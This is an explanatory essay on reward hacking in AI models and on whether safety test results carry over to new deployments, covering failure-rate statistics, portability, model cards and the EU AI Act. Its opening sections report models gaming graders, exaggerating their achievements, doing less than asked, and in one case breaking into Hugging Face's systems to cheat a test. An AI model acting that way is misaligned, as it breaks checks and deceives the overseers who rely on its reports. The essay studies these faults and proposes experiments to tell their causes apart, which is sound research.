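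Publicly released models also cheat. Højmark and colleagues report that METR, which evaluates AI models, detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. For example, some of Sol's intermediate submissions contained code meant to reveal a task's hidden tests. METR observed this during an evaluation, however, and people disagree about whether models behave the same way when they aren't being evaluated.

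### Reflexes or the pursuit of reward?

In 2026, that disagreement became public. Schoen, a researcher at Apollo Research and one of Højmark's co-authors, argues that models do adapt to what they think a grader will reward. In many coding environments, they reason about a literal grader and search for it. Schoen also thinks they consider which graders are likely in a given kind of situation, rather than drawing a strict line between graded and ungraded work.

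There is good evidence for this beyond the planted beliefs. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, an o3 checkpoint received a request for an odd number, along with data showing that the grader rewarded even ones, and chose to satisfy the grader. That example was hand-picked, but in tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints wrote about graders in 30% to 32% of their transcripts. A model may also track the grader without writing about it. A monitor that reads activations detected signs of this in about 5% of a sample of Claude Opus 4.8's training episodes, even when the prompt did not mention grading.

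Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research describes related faults in practical work in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. He reports that models exaggerate what they have achieved, do less than he asked and sometimes cheat. Cheating seems more likely as the amount of work grows. Greenblatt often runs agents for long periods without supervision on very difficult tasks, which he acknowledges is unusual. He expects fewer problems when someone works closely with a model on ordinary programming.

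The blogger nostalgebraist accepts that models can adapt to graders but thinks this explains little of what most users see. By nostalgebraist's reasoning, if Sol treated every request as it treated METR's tests, it would be almost useless, because it would keep looking for answer keys that do not exist. Yet nostalgebraist uses it nearly every day to discuss software design and write code, and has not noticed it cheating.

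To explain this, nostalgebraist distinguishes two possible results of training. One is a reflex, a habit that once raised scores and continues whatever the circumstances. The other is flexible pursuit of reward, in which the model adjusts its behavior to its information about what will earn a high score. For example, Claude Fable 5 has mannerisms that many users dislike. It can explain exactly why they don't work on a particular reader and still be unable to stop using them. A model would drop them if it were trying to please that reader, or even a grader standing in for the reader.

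On this view, a model pursues goals flexibly mainly in situations that look graded, such as an exercise with a clear goal and a score, and acts mostly on reflex in everyday use. This would also explain why a model can be helpful in everyday work yet break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on a test.

The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Reflexes alone can't explain the o3 results, because the planted documents changed the models' behaviour without any new reward. The o3 researchers also say that reward-seeking can depend on context. The two sides still disagree about how often models pursue reward in ordinary use, and whether faults such as exaggerating success are reflexes. Schoen objects that nostalgebraist relies too much on personal experience, and says that models cheat fairly regularly in everyday coding. One person's experience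 is a poor guide to how often models cheat, and a conversation about software design offers few chances to do so, but any theory has to explain why these models are so useful.

The difference between tests and daily use could have other explanations. Test runs are often long and unsupervised, while everyday users check in frequently and correct mistakes. A model might also cheat mainly when it is stuck, which happens more often in very hard tests. Some graders may use such complex criteria that helping the user is the easiest way to score well, so reinforcement learning would itself teach some of the good behaviour.

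### What would separate the explanations

Researchers could plant opposite beliefs about a grader, as Højmark and colleagues did, and then look for faults such as exaggerated success in both ordinary conversations and tasks that look like tests. Suppose one copy of a model learns that graders reward confident summaries and another learns that they penalise them. The explanations predict different results:

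| Explanation | In an ordinary conversation | In a task that looks like a test |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reflex | Both copies exaggerate equally | Both copies exaggerate equally |
| Pursuit of reward everywhere | The copies differ | The copies differ |
| Pursuit of reward only where work looks graded | The copies behave alike | The copies differ |

Models have to recall the planted beliefs equally well in both settings, so researchers would need to check recall in each. Højmark and colleagues found that models did not always recall the beliefs during tasks, and if models recalled them less in conversation, the result would wrongly favour the third explanation. Their experiments used coding tasks and the test with reports to regulators, not everyday conversations, so they do not show what happens there.

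A second experiment could test whether a model cheats more because a task looks graded or because it works for a long time without supervision. The model would get the same job either as a request from a colleague or as an exercise with a visible score, and it would work either alone for hours or with frequent check-ins. If the appearance of grading matters, the visible score should increase cheating even in short, supervised sessions. If autonomy matters more, cheating should rise in long, unsupervised runs even when the task doesn't look graded.

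The remedy depends on whether the model has learned a reflex or flexibly pursues reward. Developers may be able to remove a reflex by finding the grader that rewards it and changing the scoring. A model that flexibly pursues reward might respond to a corrected grader by behaving well only where it expects that grader. Højmark and colleagues warn that safety training could fail in the same way, by teaching the model what graders reward in certain settings without changing what it does elsewhere.

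### One kind of misalignment for each loss function?

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes offers a broader explanation, in which each kind of training signal leaves its own kind of misalignment:

| Training signal | Expected misalignment | Byrnes's example |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting text, in pretraining or supervised fine-tuning | Human vices, such as pride and spite | Microsoft's Bing chatbot urging a journalist to leave his wife |
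| Approval from people | Flattery | GPT-4o's excessive praise of users |
| An automatic checker | Meeting the literal test by any means | The break-in at Hugging Face |
| Approval from another model | Tricks that make work look better than it is | The faults Greenblatt describes |

More of one kind of training should produce more of the corresponding fault, and one model can have several.

The first row fits much of the earlier evidence. GPT-3 repeated common myths, Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples, and models fine-tuned on insecure code showed hostility like that of human villains. But predicting text does not explain why the Bing chatbot behaved so much worse than other models of its time.

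MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment fits the table less well. Their model was trained on coding tasks with automatic checks, so based on the table, we would expect literal-minded cheating. The model did cheat, but it also developed the malice that Byrnes associates with text prediction. Pretraining may have supplied the malicious character and reinforcement learning merely brought it out, which would fit the persona selection model. If so, particular faults are less closely tied to particular loss functions, since training with one signal can bring out behaviour learned from another.

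Inoculation prompting is harder to reconcile with the proposal. It changes only the instructions and leaves the tasks and the grader the same, yet it removed most of the broader misalignment. So what a model learns from a reward depends partly on whether the prompt allowed the behaviour that earned it. By contrast, Anthropic's experiment with Claude Opus 4.8 fits the table well, because that model cheated for reward without becoming malicious.

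The loss functions also matter less than the table implies. Direct preference optimisation, for example, uses the same formula whether people or models choose the better answer, so Byrnes's distinction between flattery and trickery depends on who judges the answers. Byrnes also accepts that a model can acquire the kind of misalignment associated with checkers through text prediction alone, if developers fine-tune it on records of another model cheating, so the data can matter more than the loss function.

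The proposal is still useful because it suggests where to look for a fault's origin and makes a testable prediction. Byrnes expects a model trained with both automatic checkers and model judges to infer from context which kind is grading it. It would then cheat in a literal way when it expects a checker, and try to make its work look good when it expects a judge. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same task with signs of one grader or the other and comparing the results. The prediction is less clear for a request that resembles neither kind of graded task, such as help with a letter to a landlord.

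## Whether a safety test carries over to a new use

Developers test a model before release, and other people then rely on the results for uses the tests did not cover. How far the results can be trusted for a new use depends on how it differs from the tested one.

### What a clean record in chat says about another use

Suppose a developer draws 3,000 requests at random from real chats, and the assistant handles all of them safely. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^3000, which is about 5% when p is 0.1% and smaller when p is higher. The developer can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate in chat is at most about 0.1%. For n tests without a failure, the upper bound is roughly 3/n.

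A clinic now wants the assistant to answer patients' messages. Let P(k) be the share of chat requests that are of kind k, Q(k) the share of patients' messages of that kind, and f(k) the assistant's failure rate on them. Then

failure rate in chat = Σ P(k) f(k)

failure rate at the clinic = Σ Q(k) f(k)

If no kind of request is more than M times as common at the clinic as in chat, the second sum is at most M times the first. With M = 50, the bound rises from 0.1% to 5%.

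The true rate could be that high. Suppose questions about children's drug doses make up 0.1% of chats and 5% of patients' messages, and the assistant always gets them dangerously wrong. A sample of 3,000 chats would contain three such questions on average, but would have a 5% chance of containing none. In that case, the developer would see no dangerous answers in the sample, even though the assistant would give one to 1 in 20 messages at the clinic.

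Even the 5% bound assumes that, for each kind of request, the assistant fails as often in the new use as in the original one. "Medical questions" would be too broad a category, because patients may ask harder ones than people in ordinary chats do. The bound also assumes that the assistant behaves the same way in use as it did in the test, which is doubtful for models that act differently when a task looks like a test.

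If the new use includes requests that never occur in the old one, P(k) is zero for them and no value of M is large enough. When such requests make up a share s of the new use, the most we can say is

failure rate in the new use ≤ M × failure rate in the old use + s

If 10% of the clinic's inputs are new (s = 10%), its bound is 15%. If all the inputs are new, s is 100% and the bound is uninformative. The bound is also uninformative if the outputs have effects that the test never covered, because f(k) then measures a different kind of failure. For example, a model may refuse requests at different rates in chat and when it uses tools. The new use may still be safe, but the old test can't show that it is.

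Bounding the failure rate in a new use takes far fewer tests if the developer tests in that use instead of relying on an old result. With M = 50, the developer would need about 150,000 failure-free chat tests to bound the clinic's failure rate at 0.1%, but only 3,000 failure-free tests on patients' messages. For the 5% bound, 59 tests on patients' messages would be enough. The developer also wouldn't have to estimate M when testing on patients' messages.

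Published safety scores seldom support even the first step of this calculation. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. Only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Test writers also tend to choose their prompts by hand instead of sampling them from real use. If they choose unusually hard prompts, a model may fail more often on the test than in practice, but there is no general way to convert one failure rate into the other.

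### When only the description changes

The mildest change of use keeps the decision the same and changes only its description. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (Dong, Kunievsky and Evans, 2026) studies whether a model's behaviour stays the same after such a change. It divides each situation e into x, the features that affect how good each action is, and z, everything else. In a loan application, x includes income and existing debts, and z includes the tone of the applicant's story.

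Let π(e) be the probabilities that the model gives to the possible actions, and T some summary of them, such as the average amount offered. The model's behaviour is portable with respect to T if there is a function r for which

T(π(e), x) = r(x)

in every situation under study. Behaviour can then change with the applicant's income but not with the tone of the story.

The paper's main claim is that an aligned model must be portable if two conditions hold. The value of an action to the person judging it depends only on x, and each x has exactly one best choice of probabilities, B(x). An aligned model always makes the best choice, so π(e) = B(x) whatever the wording. If a model behaves differently under two descriptions of the same decision, at least one of its choices is worse than it could have been.

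The second condition rules out ties, such as two meeting times that suit everyone equally well. An assistant could propose one in reply to a formal request and the other in reply to a casual one without leaving anyone worse off. The reverse of the claim is not true, because a model that approves every loan is perfectly portable but is a bad lender.

Portability would make old tests much more useful. Dong and colleagues prove that if a model is portable and the mix of decisions stays the same, comparing its behaviour with a fixed rule based on x gives the same expected score under every wording. In the clinic example, the developer of a portable model could ignore how patients phrase their messages and compare only how often each underlying problem comes up.

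To measure portability, Dong and colleagues gave models seven economic games and described each game in 40 ways. One description might call a player "Employee 47" and another "Participant 365", while the rules and payoffs stayed the same. Using data from several descriptions, they fitted a simple formula that predicted a model's choices from the payoffs. They fitted a second formula to data from a description left out of the first, then used both to predict new choices under that description.

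The total variation distance measures how far the two formulas disagree. It is the largest possible difference in the average of any score between 0 and 1 that depends on the predicted and actual choices. A distance of 0 means that the two formulas are interchangeable for this purpose. The average over four models was 0.349, with large differences between games:

| Game | The decision | Average distance |
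|---|---|---|
| Lottery choice | Which gamble to take | 0.052 |
| Beauty contest | A guess that depends on what others will guess | about 0.20 |
| Two-by-two games | One of two moves against an opponent | about 0.20 |
| Public goods | How much to pay into a shared pot | 0.464 |
| Ultimatum | A split of money that the other player can reject | 0.480 |
| Dictator | How much money to give away | 0.525 |
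| Trust | How much to entrust to a partner | 0.525 |

Asking the models to reason in writing before they chose lowered the average distance from 0.373 to 0.326. It cut the distance by 80% in the two-by-two games but raised it by 21% in the ultimatum game, where much of the written reasoning was about fairness. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason, played three of the games and came close to the best of the other models in each.

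The figure of 0.349 sounds worse than it is. It compares two predictions of a model's choices, not the choices themselves, and the researchers sorted the predictions into as many as 20 narrow bands, so a small difference can count as a full disagreement. The formula from other descriptions had an ordinary prediction error only about 3% higher without written reasoning and 1% higher with it. Knowing which description the model had read explained another 7.6 percentage points of the variation in its choices without written reasoning, and 3.4 points with it. Descriptions therefore affect these models, but modestly on average.

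Whether the descriptions were irrelevant is also debatable. The largest distances came from games about sharing and trust, and many people would think it right to treat a colleague differently from an anonymous participant. On that view, the relationship is part of x, and responding to it is not an error. The result for lotteries is easier to interpret, and the models were nearly portable there.

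The four main models, including GPT-4.1-nano and Llama 3.1, are also small or old by the standards of late 2026, and the games did not test safety. Still, most repurposing changes much more than the task's description. A developer who finds that a model's decisions vary with the wording has good reason to distrust an old test when the inputs, tools and consequences change as well.

### Intended use in model cards

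Anyone who wants to reuse a model needs to know which use its developers tested. Many developers publish a model card, a short document in a format that Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. The format includes sections on intended use, evaluation data, test results and ethical considerations, and a card can also list out-of-scope uses.

Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2024), in *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models*, collected 2,347 model cards and introductory files from GitHub and Hugging Face and searched them for words related to ethics. After removing irrelevant documents and copies, they analysed 265 in detail. The three largest themes were restrictions on use, risks in the model's behaviour, and ways to reduce those risks. But most documents described risks only briefly, and the few suggestions for reducing them were rarely concrete enough to follow.

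Many projects also had identical text on ethics. A copied warning may still be true, particularly if one model is a version of the other, but it is poor evidence that anyone tested the model it is now attached to. The study covers only open models whose documents mention ethics, so it doesn't show how often developers in general state an intended use, or how good the longer documents from leading AI companies are.

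Developers can also ignore a model card. OpenAI's card for CLIP put every deployed use out of scope, but developers still built the model into products. Cards would be more useful for judging a new use if they listed the kinds of request in the tests, the number of each, and the tools the model had. A clinic could then see whether the tests included the kinds of questions its patients ask, which it can't learn from a statement that the model is for "general assistance".

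### Changed purposes under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, gives a system's stated purpose legal weight. Its strictest rules, apart from outright bans, apply to high-risk uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists several, including scoring exams, sorting job applicants' CVs and deciding who gets credit. Most of the duties fall on the provider, usually the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, rather than on the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

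The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions. *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, lists technical documents, instructions and sales materials among the evidence for this purpose. The range of evidence matters because a maker's own accounts of a tool's purpose can conflict, as Northpointe's did over COMPAS.

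Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, anyone who changes the purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk also becomes its provider, with all of a provider's duties. The rule expressly covers general-purpose systems. For example, a company that sets up a general chat assistant to rank job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if it changed only the instructions. A company also becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one that remains high-risk.

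The original provider is then no longer the provider of that system, but it must help the new provider. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment from July 2026, specifies what this help includes. Where relevant, the original provider must supply technical documents, give access for testing, and disclose known limitations and failure modes to the new provider. A company needs this information to judge whether an old test applies to its new use.

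The original provider, however, owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave the new provider to find the failures itself. Another paragraph of Article 25 may partly fill this gap by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and access the provider needs. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt from this requirement, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

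These duties do not apply yet. The July 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, largely because technical standards were late. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated that month). Rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

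High-risk systems that were on the market before these dates do not have to meet the new requirements until their design changes significantly. The amendment's explanation of this grace period does not address systems whose purpose changes while their design stays the same, which is how most of the repurposing described so far happens.

The Act doesn't settle who is responsible for a modified general-purpose model, so the Commission issued guidance on 18 July 2025. According to the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model if it uses a third as much computation as the original training did. For Olmo 3, which was trained on 5.9 trillion tokens, that would take roughly 2 trillion tokens of further training.

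Hardly any fine-tuning comes close to this threshold, yet in Guo and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples was enough to remove most of Llama's refusals. The threshold usefully spares thousands of small companies the duties of a model developer, but the amount of computation is a poor guide to whether old safety results still hold. These companies may still have duties for the products they build. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* notes that the provider of a model and the provider of a system that contains it can be different companies, each with its own obligations.

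Article 25 also leaves out many changes of use. A company might turn a chat assistant into an agent that sorts its staff's email. If this doesn't count as a high-risk use, the article doesn't make the company the provider of a high-risk system, even though the agent can delete the wrong messages. The law distinguishes uses mainly by the risk to people's health, safety and rights, not by how much they differ from the uses that were tested.

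### A model without a single purpose

The idea of an intended purpose comes from product safety law, where it works well for products such as kettles and lawnmowers. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* argues that it fits poorly with systems such as ChatGPT, which have no specific purpose. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) adds that the purpose and risk class of agents can be hard to determine. For example, an agent with access to a company's files could draft a newsletter and shortlist job applicants on the same day.

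A provider might try to avoid the high-risk rules by saying as little as possible about a system's purpose. The Commission's draft guidelines on classification, published for consultation, single out systems whose documents present them as suitable for all sorts of contexts without defining the permitted uses or specifically excluding high-risk ones. This suggests that vagueness will not reliably exempt a system from the rules, although clearly excluding high-risk uses may.

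One way to address this difficulty is to test each deployment instead of the model in general. In *The Gold in Bias*, Maghool and Ceravolo (2026) argue that a trustworthy system needs both internal validity, meaning that its behaviour comes from its intended design, and external validity, meaning that its performance holds up outside controlled tests. External validity is hard to establish without the actual users, inputs and tools, which the deploying organisation knows best. For example, the clinic can collect 59 real messages more easily than the developer can guess what patients will ask.

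Testing only at deployment also has problems. A small clinic may not be able to tell a subtly wrong answer from a right one, and it can't examine how the model was trained. Thousands of organisations would each have to discover the same defect in a shared model. Local tests also can't rule out rare disasters, because showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure. Some dangers, such as detailed help with building a weapon, matter in almost every use, so it makes sense for the developer to test for them once, before release.

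A developer who can't predict how often each kind of request will occur can test the kinds separately. If it runs 3,000 tests on each of ten kinds and finds no failures, it can be 95% confident that all ten failure rates are at most about 0.18%, and therefore that the rate for any mixture of them is too. The factor of 50 no longer applies, because this limit doesn't depend on how common each kind is in the new use. The clinic would then have to test only the kinds of message that the developer left out, and check a sample of the others to see whether the published rates hold with its own patients and software.

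This arrangement depends on developers publishing results in enough detail and on deployers noticing when their use changes. Noticing is hard with a general chat product, because no organisation decides on the new use. For example, a person who has been getting help with a tax form may then ask the same assistant about chest pain, without anyone running a test in between.
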